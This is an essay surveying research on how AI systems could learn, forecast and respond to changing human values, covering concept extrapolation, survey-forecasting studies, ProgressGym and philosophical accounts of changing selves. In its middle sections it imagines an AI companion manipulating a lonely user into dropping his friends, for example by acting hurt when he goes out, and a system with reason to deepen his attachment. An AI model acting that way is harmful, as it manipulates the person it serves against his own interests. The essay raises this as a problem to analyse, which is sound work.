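One test uses pictures of lions and huskies. Suppose every husky in the training pictures stands on snow and every lion on dry grass. An ordinary program learns one rule to separate them, which may be whether the background is white or yellow. A program that extrapolates concepts would also use new, unlabelled pictures, some showing a husky on grass, to produce two rules, one for the animal and one for the background. A person could then choose between the rules by labelling a single picture.

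*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of the same problem. A program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described a benchmark his group had published. Its training pictures show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures could write "happy" across a miserable face if it learned to edit text. The benchmark tests whether a program can detect that the expression and the word no longer match, and produce a candidate goal for each.

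The number of possible goals grows very quickly with the number of features that always matched in training. With two such features, such as the face and the word, the program has never seen two of the four combinations. It could label each of those two either way, so four rules fit the training data. With three features, 64 rules fit, and with five, more than a billion do.

Armstrong's work on images suggested a way to narrow these down. He imagined pictures of two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any curve of either digit. If it then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits are the features that can differ. Hospital records from before the ventilator held few if any comparable cases, in which the heart and brain definitions of death gave different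 answers, so a learner would have needed a good enough model of medicine to imagine one.

Once an AI has several possible goals, it can ask a person to choose between them, or it can look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose an AI that has to prevent deaths keeps both the heart and the brain definitions of death. If a patient's brain has stopped working, it could leave the ventilator on and ask the doctors. This avoids a mistake that Franklin and colleagues describe, in which a police AI that had learned only the older heart definition arrests heart transplant surgeons. But leaving the ventilator on is risky for someone who will die tonight without a donated organ.

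Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that value extrapolation must work or must fail, because people don't have one complete set of values for a machine to reach or miss. He took encouragement from history, where he saw a relatively straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though such a line is much easier to see in hindsight. In another of his examples, the everyday idea of temperature led directly to two concepts, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

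He moved from Oxford to the company Aligned AI to develop the approach, and his group planned to extend it from images to systems that act. The work on images tests whether a program can find the alternatives, which would be useful, but a person who labels a husky already knows what a husky is, while people may not yet know what they would come to value. By 2023, Franklin and colleagues considered it essential to keep retraining a system on new data while people use it. If they are right, even a system that predicts changes in values would need retraining as those values change.

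### Working out one value from another

Philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks that many values in new situations are easier to predict than they look. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because people care about their health. He represents the value of an outcome o as

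V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's effects on other valued outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person cares about o for its own sake. Suppose a woman rates having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is 0.15 × 100 = 15. A machine could work this out even if she had never heard of the vaccine, provided it could predict what she would believe about it.

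The method should work well for new medicines, new kinds of accident and most catastrophes, since these matter to people mainly through things they already care about. It helps less with the semi-sentient teddy bears. A machine could predict how useful owners would find the bears, but it would also need r(o), how much people would care about the bears for their own sake, and people haven't settled that.

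### Giving a person more time to think

Amplification and debate try to predict the judgement a person might reach after far more thought than she has time for, by helping her reason towards it. In amplification, which Christiano developed, she splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and she combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to reproduce the combined result and let her use it on harder questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and point out each other's mistakes while she judges.

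She could ask assistants what the bears can feel, whether they object to being owned, and what becomes of them when an owner dies before she answers whether a company may make them. Her answer would probably be much better than one given without this help. But small mistakes can add up. If each question splits into five, four rounds of splitting turn the original question into 625 small ones. If the final answer depended on all of them, and each had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 0.2%. Repeated checking can catch random mistakes, but it is less effective against a bias that affects all the answers, such as having compared the bears to pets from the start.

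Both methods also rely on what people can put into words. A woman might read a letter and feel at once that it is condescending, yet find nothing wrong with any single sentence. If she gave each sentence to a different assistant, each might report that its sentence was polite. Moral judgement may often work this way. Someone uneasy about owning a contented bear may have noticed something important that none of her subquestions mention, or may only be reacting to the brain tissue.

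Leaving intuition out could help in very unfamiliar situations, where Shah expected quick value judgements to be badly wrong. But people often notice a bad argument because its conclusion feels wrong, and leaving intuition out removes that check.

Debate needs a judge who can tell when a debater is misleading her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's suspicions were almost unrelated to how inaccurate an AI's claims were. But the experiments had no opponent to point out the false claims, so they don't show that debate fails. An opponent could fairly easily expose a false statistic about the bears. Exposing a misleading argument is harder when both sides have the facts right and disagree about whether a contented servant is wronged.

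### Forecasting the next survey

Statistical forecasting has a great practical advantage over the other methods, because researchers can wait and see whether a forecast was right. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested language models on the General Social Survey, which Kiley and Vaisey also used. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the results for 16 questions up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 results.

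The model's predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 results. The model usually predicted the direction of change correctly but underestimated its size. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, while the model predicted 46%.

This was only partly a forecast. The model's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have learned how opinion had moved in 11 of the 14 years. Ghenis acknowledges this risk and ran a cleaner test on two questions with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began.

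| Question | Forecast for 2024 | Model's 90% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | 69% | 66–72% | 54.7% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 73% | 70–76% | 68.5% |

Both results fell outside ranges that should have contained them 90% of the time. Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021, and GPT-4o predicted that it would keep rising. It fell instead, and a prediction of no change from 2021 would have had half the error. Acceptance fell by 10 points even among people under 30, so older people dying and younger ones growing up can't explain the drop.

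Part of the dip may come from a change in how the survey was done rather than a change in opinion. The survey used face-to-face interviews until 2020 and was mainly online by 2024, and people may answer sensitive questions differently on a screen. 2024 was also a bitter election year. Ghenis suspects the dip is temporary in a trend that has lasted nearly 50 years, and that may be right. But a forecaster in 2021 would have had no obvious way to tell that this trend was about to pause while the one on abortion would continue.

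Ghenis also made forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, after widening the model's ranges to match its past errors. By 2024, acceptance of same-sex relations was already below the 80% range for 2030. The 2050 range for support for legal marijuana is 57% to 103%.

He would rather forecast what people would value under stated conditions, such as material abundance and time to deliberate. In 2024, 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter, so he suggests that a richer society might be more accepting. He notes that this doesn't show that money causes the difference. A forecast about abundance also can't be scored until abundance arrives, so it loses the main advantage of forecasting.

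*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict the most common World Values Survey answers among 28 groups of Chinese people and 23 groups of Americans, defined by sex, age, education and income. The researchers trained the models on the changes between two earlier rounds of the survey, then had them predict answers for 2018 in China and 2017 in the United States. On questions that had appeared in every round, the best models scored about 82 out of 100 for China and 80 for the United States. The same models scored 60 and 54 when given only each group's characteristics.

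These scores may overstate how well the models predict. Pi and colleagues did not compare them with a forecast that simply repeats each group's previous answer, and most groups' favourite answers may not have changed in six years. Developers also trained the models well after 2018, so the training data may have included the outcomes. It was also easy to make the predictions worse. When Pi and colleagues gave one model three randomly chosen news events, its score for China was 50, compared with 67 when they gave it none.

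### Nine centuries of text

Surveys cover too short a period to show much about how people came to reject slavery or judicial torture. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used books, legal texts and other documents dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a small and a large version of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stood in for the people of their time. The researchers compared the models using 5,104 questions that measured 19 aspects of morality and worldview.

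An AI then learned, century by century, from each stand-in's preferences between pairs of answers. One method retrained it on the latest preferences. Another extended the trend and trained it on the projected preferences. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, if stand-ins favoured an answer by 10 points in one century and by 20 in the next, the main version of this second method would train the AI on a margin of 40, the projection for two centuries later.

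The table gives each method's best score on two tests, one of how closely the AI matched the present century and one of how closely it matched later centuries. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different scales.

| Training method | Matching the present: retrained | Matching the present: extrapolated | Matching the future: retrained | Matching the future: extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
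| RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 7.0 | 6.9 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Extrapolating greatly improved how well RLHF matched future values, but the best score came from an AI that didn't use extrapolation. With RLHF, extrapolating also improved the match with present values, which suggests that it made training more stable, whether or not it also predicted moral change. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

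A more basic problem is how well the models stand in for people of the past. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on anything medieval, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had limited success in reflecting historical trends. The documents were almost all in English, and people who couldn't write left few of them. Even with perfect models, nine centuries would give only eight changes from one century to the next to learn from.

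### When the forecast is right

A forecast of what people will value can be accurate and still be a bad goal for an AI. In Pakistan, more people came to value obedience in children over successive rounds of the World Values Survey. An AI that had predicted this could have urged Pakistani parents decades earlier to be stricter, but the accuracy of its prediction would not have been a reason for them to listen.

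In one test, ProgressGym scores an AI on how closely it matches the values of later centuries, which Qiu and colleagues call a "measure of progress". They say they make no assumption about which direction progress takes, but the score measures progress only if later values are better. An AI in 1600 could have earned some credit for predicting that the English would come to accept plantation slavery.

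Coherent extrapolated volition tries to avoid this by asking what people would want if they knew more, which may be quite different from what they will want. De Font-Reaulx gives the smaller example of a man who wants to smoke because he falsely believes that smoking is almost harmless, and who would stop if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. Yudkowsky thought that people should seldom act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He made an exception for a superintelligence, because he thought that granting a fatal wish against the person's better interests was little different from murder.

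Ghenis sees forecasts as information for public debate, and would not use them to override what people want now unless those people had democratically agreed to it. Forecasts could also serve as warnings, much as Yudkowsky's machine would give more weight to objections from people's future selves than to their approval. If a forecast gives a 30% chance that people will come to see the bears as persons, a company has a reason not to destroy its records of how to care for them, whether or not it believes that view is correct.

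If an AI acts on a forecast that people will accept the bears, it can also help make that forecast come true, just as an AI acting on an early poll could.

The order in which a machine extends people's values can also matter. Armstrong told AXRP that the machine could start with people's ordinary preferences and then fit those to their meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer), or it could do the reverse. He didn't know which would be better. For example, a man might dislike most new technology but wish he were more open-minded. If the machine extends his dislikes first, he may reject copied minds and then become slightly more accepting. If it makes him more open-minded first, he may be curious about the first copied mind he meets and never come to dislike them.

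Developers could run such a procedure in both orders and compare the answers. If the answers differed, developers would have good reason to stop and ask him. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both answers might rest on the same mistake about who he is.

### Whether small errors would correct themselves

All these methods would probably get people's values slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on what happens when a person or machine goes on reflecting from the wrong starting point. Dai raises this question in "A broad basin of attraction around human values?", an essay listed in AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*. A basin of attraction is like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the same place at the bottom wherever it is released, so a small error in where it starts makes no difference.

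There are reasons to hope that an AI could start with somewhat mistaken values and still arrive at the right ones. People's values overlap, so a mistake about one often conflicts with others. Someone who believes that honesty doesn't matter with strangers may notice the problem when a stranger lies to her. An AI that wanted the right values, and knew it might not have them, would also have a reason to look for its own errors and let people correct them. Armstrong told AXRP that if concept extrapolation worked fantastically well, developers could get good results by "just pointing vaguely at good outcomes in the world", but he didn't expect it to work that well.

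But reflection has to use the values it starts with. It might help a machine notice that it applied fairness inconsistently, but a machine that had learned everything except concern for animals might find nothing to correct, because its other values could be consistent without it. The more options such a machine could search, the more likely it would be to find one that was excellent by its own standards but terrible for animals.

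It may also be hard to tell early on whether errors are shrinking or growing. If each round of reflection reduced an error by a tenth, about 12% would be left after 20 rounds, whereas if each round increased it by a tenth, the error would be almost seven times its original size. After one round, the two cases would differ by only a fifth of the original error, which could easily be hidden by the ordinary variation in people's answers.

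Reflection could also lead people to several different sets of values. Two people with slightly different values might each reflect carefully, correct every inconsistency and end up further apart than they began. Countries did move apart on most of the values that the World Values Survey has tracked since 1981, but this is weak evidence that reflection drives people apart, because few people in those years changed their views through careful reflection. A better test would be to divide people with similar views into separate groups, have them think and argue about an unfamiliar question for months, and then check whether the groups had moved closer together. The results would be much less informative about machines than about people, because machines may start with kinds of errors that no human group has ever started with.

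## Which changes in values an AI should accept

Even if an AI could perfectly track what someone wants now and forecast what they will want later, it would still have to choose which to act on when the two conflict.

Kanwal and Tran note that people can come to depend on AI therapists or AI romantic partners as their main source of support. Suppose Martin, who lives alone, sees friends twice a week and thinks friendship is one of the best things in his life. He starts talking to an AI companion. A year later he spends every evening with it, turns down invitations and says he no longer wants human friends. He seems content. The companion could encourage Martin to ring his friends, or it could accept that he has changed and help him enjoy his evenings.

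### Martin in January and Martin a year later

If the companion went by what Martin wanted in January, it would keep sending him back to his friends. This would protect him from a machine that talked him out of his friendships but, like the "initial reward" rule, it could hold him to values he had outgrown. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. An AI that followed her earlier values would tell her to join the band, which few people would consider good advice.

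Judging by Martin's later values has the opposite problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information and time to think. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. The parent comes to love the child so much that they are glad of the government's methods even after learning about them. Under this test, the more completely an influence changes someone, the more likely it is to pass, and Martin's companion would pass too.

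The test could require Martin's approval both before and after the change. His year with the companion would then fail, because he would have objected in January. But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that approval at both times isn't enough. A person might rate life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120, but rate them at 12 and 8 after adopting. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet adopting would give them a life they rate at 12, while without children they would have a life they still rate at 120.

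### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves, each with the values of one period of life. The present self chooses on behalf of the whole group, using a weighted average of their ratings. If we ignore past selves, the score of an outcome is

w × (present self's rating) + (1 − w) × (rating by the self who would live with it)

where w is the weight of the present self, between 0 and 1.

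In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. Police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then rate that job at 10. Conservation work would not change her values, so it scores 5 however her present and future values are weighted. If her present values get weight w and her future values get 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w), which is more than 5 if w is below 5/7.

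Suppose Martin in January rates a life with friends at 10 and a life with only the companion at 4, but would rate the life with the companion at 12 after a year. With equal weights, the life with the companion scores 8, and the life with friends scores higher. If the companion could make him devoted enough to rate life with it at 20, that life would score 12 and come out ahead. A system that used this method would therefore have a reason to strengthen his attachment. Pettigrew also requires the weighted scores to favour the influence afterwards, but that would offer little protection, because a devoted Martin would probably approve.

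Pettigrew accepts a similar result for parents. In one of his examples, someone rates parenthood at 8 and staying childless at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. Even if the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38, and Pettigrew concludes that a government may nudge this person to adopt. That may be acceptable for parenthood, but it is harder to accept when a product nudges people into becoming attached to it.

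A person can use these weights to resist some changes in values. Pettigrew thinks a person normally owes every self some weight, but owes none to a self with morally abhorrent values, and may give less to one whose values seem alien. Martin in January could therefore give less weight to a future self who has dropped all his friends.

The method's result also depends on how the decision is described. In one of Pettigrew's calculations, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1 when the outcome is described only as "being Sophie's parent". If the description also includes whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent's tastes shift as evidence about her comes in, adopting scores 0 and not adopting scores 1. Pettigrew proposes that the description include everything that any of the person's selves would ever care about. To do this for Martin, an AI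 would have to predict everything he would ever care about, which is most of the forecasting problem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up separate selves overlooks the practical unity that makes someone one person. In January, Martin might promise to be his friend's best man the following spring, and he wouldn't think he was promising for somebody else.

### Preferences about preferences

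The companion could also follow Martin's meta-preferences. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has a better balance, would change him. An AI that protected his present values would keep him away from Gail, but one that asked him how he wanted to change would encourage him to see her.

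Martin might have said in January that he wanted to worry less about his friends' opinions, but never to stop wanting friends. An AI that followed these wishes would accept his growing independence but resist any loss of his desire for friends. This is more flexible than holding him to everything he wanted in January.

A year later, though, Martin may also be glad to have become someone who doesn't need people. Pettigrew points out that people's higher-order preferences often change along with their ordinary ones, so the AI still has to choose between the earlier and the later set. It is also unclear why the higher-order preference should take priority, since someone who enjoys company but wishes he didn't might be better off giving up the wish.

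Martin could act on his January meta-preference himself by setting the companion to switch off after an hour each evening, much like a social media app that Pettigrew discusses. The limit would remove an option that Martin would later want, and many philosophers think that removing someone's options reduces their autonomy. The effect on Martin's autonomy depends on whether autonomy belongs to him as a whole person or to each of his selves separately, which Pettigrew leaves open.

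### How the change came about

*The Value Change Problem*, Ammann's 2023 essay series, focuses on how a change in values happened rather than whether the new values are better than the old ones. Ammann wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor to prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects his friend hears something in jazz that he is missing, and spends weeks listening until he hears it too. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third watches whatever a recommender system supplies, like the listener whose music app kept playing her more jazz. All three end up with the same taste, so if one change is worse than another, it must be because of how it came about. Ammann suggests asking how far the person directed the change and whether they could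 have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The recommender case falls between the other two. Nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the viewer had not set out to love jazz, and the system was built more to earn money than to broaden anyone's tastes.

This standard would rule out some changes that most people would welcome. Ammann considers a button that would make everyone in the world opposed to war, and concludes that nobody should press it unless people could back out. Ammann accepts this result because giving up the standard could allow much worse changes.

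By this standard, the change in Martin's values would be legitimate if he had found his friendships draining for a long time, took several breaks from the companion, saw his friends during them, and decided that he preferred a quieter life. It would not be legitimate if the companion had messaged him whenever he went out and sounded hurt when he came home late. Ammann offered the account as a starting point, to be tested on cases such as parenting and education. Those cases will be difficult because children direct very little of what shapes them, yet most people think a good upbringing is legitimate.

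### Wanting what is available

Martin might also have changed without any pressure from the companion. Perhaps his friends moved away in the spring, and he stopped wanting friends because he had none. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what you can have, as an injured runner might take up painting. Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want very little. If a government judged their lives by whether they got what they wanted, it might conclude that they needed no help.

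A companion that gave Martin what he wanted could make the same mistake. It could even cause the shortage he adapts to. If he declines enough invitations, his friends will stop sending them, and staying in may be his only option after a few months.

One way to investigate is to make the missing option available again. If an old friend moves back and Martin is soon out twice a week, he had probably adapted to having nobody to see. If he still stays at home, the evidence is weaker, since he may have lost the habit of going out or may truly prefer his evenings alone. An AI should also be slow to dismiss what people say they want as adaptation. Nearly everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available to them, so an AI that could set such tastes aside could overrule almost anyone.

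### What a system could observe

In all these stories Martin stays at home every evening, whether he thought carefully about it, gave in to pressure or had nobody to visit. Each standard therefore needs evidence beyond his choices.

| Standard | What the system would need to know | Why it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | What Martin said and did before the change | He had never tried the alternative |
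| Later values | What he says now | He may be repeating the companion's arguments |
| Weighted selves | How strongly he feels at each time, on a single scale, and how much each self should count | He may never have decided how much each self counts |
| Meta-preferences | How he said in January that he would like to change | He may have had no view until somebody asked |
| Process | What the companion said, what its developers rewarded, and whether he could easily take a break | The same message may help one user and put pressure on another |

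Pettigrew suggests estimating a person's weights from what they and other people have said and chosen. But he notes that many people have never thought carefully about how much their retired selves should count, even though this affects how much they ought to save.

The company that runs the companion could learn more from an experiment. Suppose it gives half its new users the usual version and the other half a version that encourages them to see friends. After a year, 40% of the first group and 25% of the second no longer want human friends. Of every 40 people who lost interest in human friends with the usual version, at least 15 would have stayed interested with the other version. The experiment couldn't show whether Martin was one of them. It also couldn't show whether the influence was legitimate, because a good friend's advice would also produce a difference between two groups.

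### Norms for a companion

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the standards of its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy Martin's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They accept that an AI can sometimes serve what a person would want if better informed. If Martin stopped seeing his friends because he wrongly believed they disliked him, the companion could help him find out the truth. But if he has all the facts and has simply changed, his later preferences are no better informed than his earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them on that basis.

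Users, their families, doctors and developers might agree that an AI companion must not discourage other relationships or act hurt when someone logs off, and that it must help any user who wants to get back in touch with a friend. The companion could follow these rules without deciding which Martin was right. Developers would also ask raters whether a reply discouraged the user from seeing other people, instead of which reply they liked better.

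The people negotiating would still need some view about which changes are acceptable. But they could argue about it in public and revise it, and the machine wouldn't have to settle it privately with Martin.

Norms are probably steadier than one person's preferences in some ways. A companion that changes Martin's mind doesn't change what his whole society expects of companions, and one rater's mistake hardly matters if thousands of people help set a rule. Changes to written rules also leave dated records. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not measure whether norms are steadier, but researchers could do so by asking the same people, several months apart, what they want from a companion and what companions in general should be allowed to do.

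Norms change with technology, as they did when mobile phones made it rude to be unreachable. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who described several ways a society's values can change. For instance, people may acquire or abandon a value, or a value may spread to different parts of society. A rule can also keep its wording while its meaning changes, as with the rule that surgeons may take organs only from the dead.

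Norms are least reliable as a separate check when an AI influences many people at once. Take the rule that AI companions shouldn't discourage users' other relationships, and suppose 70% of people without a companion support it but only 30% of people with one do. If 5% of the population has a companion, overall support is 68%. If 60% does, support falls to 46%, less than a majority, even though the effect on each user is no larger. Many of the people renegotiating the rule would then be people the companions had already changed.

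New roles also start with few norms. People can borrow from what they expect of friends and therapists, but those expectations conflict. A friend may ask someone to stay for another hour, while a therapist is supposed to help clients manage without therapy.

### Keeping change within limits

Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to directly manage their influence on people's values. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering changing systems, such as the temperature of a room. It counts a person's preferences and beliefs among the things the AI affects, as the dynamic-reward model does with frames of mind. It also separates the AI's actions from the way people at the company design the interaction, such as how options appear on the screen.

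The system would try to improve the person's well-being within five limits. It must not increase conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments. She must endorse the result at the end. The system must not shift her preferences too far or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Martin's companion could satisfy several of these limits. Martin endorses his new life at the end of the year, and giving up on friendship may have reduced his inner conflict, since he no longer feels guilty about staying in. If the companion never told him anything false, it also respected the limit on factual errors. The duty to keep his options open would favour making sure he could still return to his friends, but that duty weakens as the companion becomes more confident about what he wants.

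That leaves the limit on influence, which Kanwal and Tran write in two parts. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences they would expect Martin to have with the companion and the ones they would expect under some baseline, such as no companion. Then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

where B is a total budget for influence. Suppose Martin's wish for friends would have stayed at 80 out of 100 without the companion but has fallen to 20. The distance is 60, so the companion breaks the limit if δ_max is 30.

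The formula has some odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline, so Martin's preferences could move by 30 points overnight. A change also counts against the budget at every step for as long as it lasts. A lasting shift of 10 points uses up 520 in a year of weekly steps, even if it is a love of jazz that he is glad to have. And because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite risks cancel out. If the companion is equally likely to move Martin's wish for friends up or down by 20 points, his expected preference stays at 80 and the measured influence is zero. Kanwal and Tran call the proposal a sketch and leave the measure of distance open, so later versions could correct these problems.

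A more serious objection is that the proposal gives whoever runs the system authority over people's values. Kanwal and Tran call the five limits "meta-preferences", but they chose these limits themselves, and Martin may not share them. Somebody also has to choose the budget, the baseline and the estimate of his well-being. If the baseline were a good human tutor instead of no intervention, the same limits would allow a system to influence people much more. Kanwal and Tran also say that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, and that a system may then have to intervene.

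Their defence is that AI systems influence people's preferences anyway, so stating the limits openly is better than leaving them hidden in a product's design. This is a good argument for having limits, but a weaker one for letting the system steer people towards better values, because a rule against pushing Martin too far gives a company much less power than a goal of improving him.

Pettigrew makes a related argument about governments. He objects to a government shaping its citizens' goals because it has so much power over them, and compares this to party propaganda in schools. He doesn't think a nudge is wrong merely because it helps to form someone's goals, since family, friends and the media do that too, and the person may endorse the result on reflection. He suggests that his objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over a person's life, which could include a company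 whose AI companion talks to millions of people every evening. He is more willing to allow nudges towards goals that people would have chosen themselves if they had thought about it, but he requires strong evidence of this, which he says is hard to get.

A company that charges by the month also has an interest in setting a generous budget. Regulators or Martin could set it instead. If Martin set his own limits in January, nobody else would gain power over his values, but he might be unable to loosen those limits later, even if he had good reasons. He could be allowed to loosen them after a month's notice, so that one lonely evening would not be enough.

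## Slowing change so that people can keep up

A month's notice would give Martin time to think before he loosened his limits. Some proposals would similarly give whole societies more time. If people need experience and discussion to judge a new technology, the next one may arrive before they have finished. Dai warned about this difference in pace in 2018. People could reduce it by slowing technology down or by settling moral questions faster.

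A formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, shows how these trade off. In the long run, the average number of questions that people have not yet settled is

L = λ × W

where λ is how many new questions arise each year and W is how many years each takes to settle. Suppose technology raises one hard moral question every five years, and each takes 15 years to settle. On average, three will be open at any time. If AI raises the rate to two a year, 30 will be open. Halving either the rate or the settling time would bring this down to 15.

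The true effect could be larger, because the same voters and legislators have to think about all 30 questions, which may make each one take longer. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has counted how often such questions arise, and the historical cases took very different lengths of time. The formula also counts every question equally, though an open question does little harm if nobody has to act on it yet, or if people can undo what they have done.

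### Decisions that can wait

Suppose a country is considering a permanent law that would give copied people the vote. The law has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a value of −100. Passing it now has an expected value of 20. If the country waits ten years, learns for certain whether the law is good, and passes it only if it is, the expected value is 60. Waiting is therefore better if the harm from the delay is less than 40.

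But people may still be unsure after ten years. If their verdict then has a 75% chance of being right, the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 100 = 35, so the country gains only 15, before subtracting what is lost by delaying. If people learn nothing in that time, it gains nothing. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. If people's values don't settle the question yet, a delay gives them time to form a view, which may have value that the calculation doesn't include.

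The country might try a temporary law instead, but its effects could be permanent even if no one intended that. Suppose the law allows copying for one year, and by the end of the year there are 10,000 copied people with jobs and friends. Parliament could ban further copying, but it could not undo the change without killing the copied people.

Many changes become hard to reverse without any single decision that people could have postponed. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, points out that many people's small choices often add up within a few decades to a change that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, no legislature voted on whether people should arrange their lives around cars. In a discussion of the article, one reader suggested forbidding only changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The reply was that if cost doesn't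 matter, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible. A rule against irreversible change therefore needs a limit on the cost of reversal, and people would disagree about where to set it.

### Ten thousand years of philosophy

The most ambitious proposal for postponing decisions is the "long reflection", which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have both defended. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explains its purpose. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery, even though he was brilliant and cared deeply about morality. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold some views that are just as bad, and could spread them across the galaxy if they acted too soon.

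Under his proposal, people would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion of them would then spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one plan. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of it as seven hours of an 80-year life. In another interview he suggested a million years, which would be equivalent to about a month.

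Meanwhile, people would try to improve whatever seems good on almost any moral view, such as knowledge, empathy and cooperation. AI systems could offer arguments and create new experiences that might inform people's judgement. But MacAskill thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. People would make the judgements themselves and might hand them over to AI very gradually. He hoped they would converge on an answer. If they didn't, they could compromise and devote different parts of the universe to different ideals.

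Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which Hanson quotes at length, places the reflection between reaching safety and "achieving our potential". Ord wants people to be confident of their broad aims before they take any bold step that might lock in much of the future, including genetic changes to human biology. He also hopes to reach safety with as few binding international rules as possible, because a world government could turn totalitarian or make bad values permanent.

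A machine that learned values during a long reflection could wait for people's conclusions and would not have to forecast them. But the reflection starts only after people have made themselves safe, and by then they may have lived with advanced AI for decades. They would have had to decide about copied voters and semi-sentient bears on the way. A more gradual version may be more useful for such questions. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's idea of a global constitutional convention that people keep extending as they discover more to consider. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society that is well placed to steer itself towards a very good future.)

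### Entering a long reflection and leaving it

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that people could not reach safety without first making the decisions they meant to postpone. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill also imagines that the people doing the reflecting may have enhanced their own intelligence, though whether to do that is one of the main questions they would need to consider. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports a similar criticism, that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may make no sense.

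Hanson objects mainly that stopping every practically irreversible change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People who grew up in such a static world might also come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Its members might sincerely believe that humanity needed more time, and nobody could prove them wrong.

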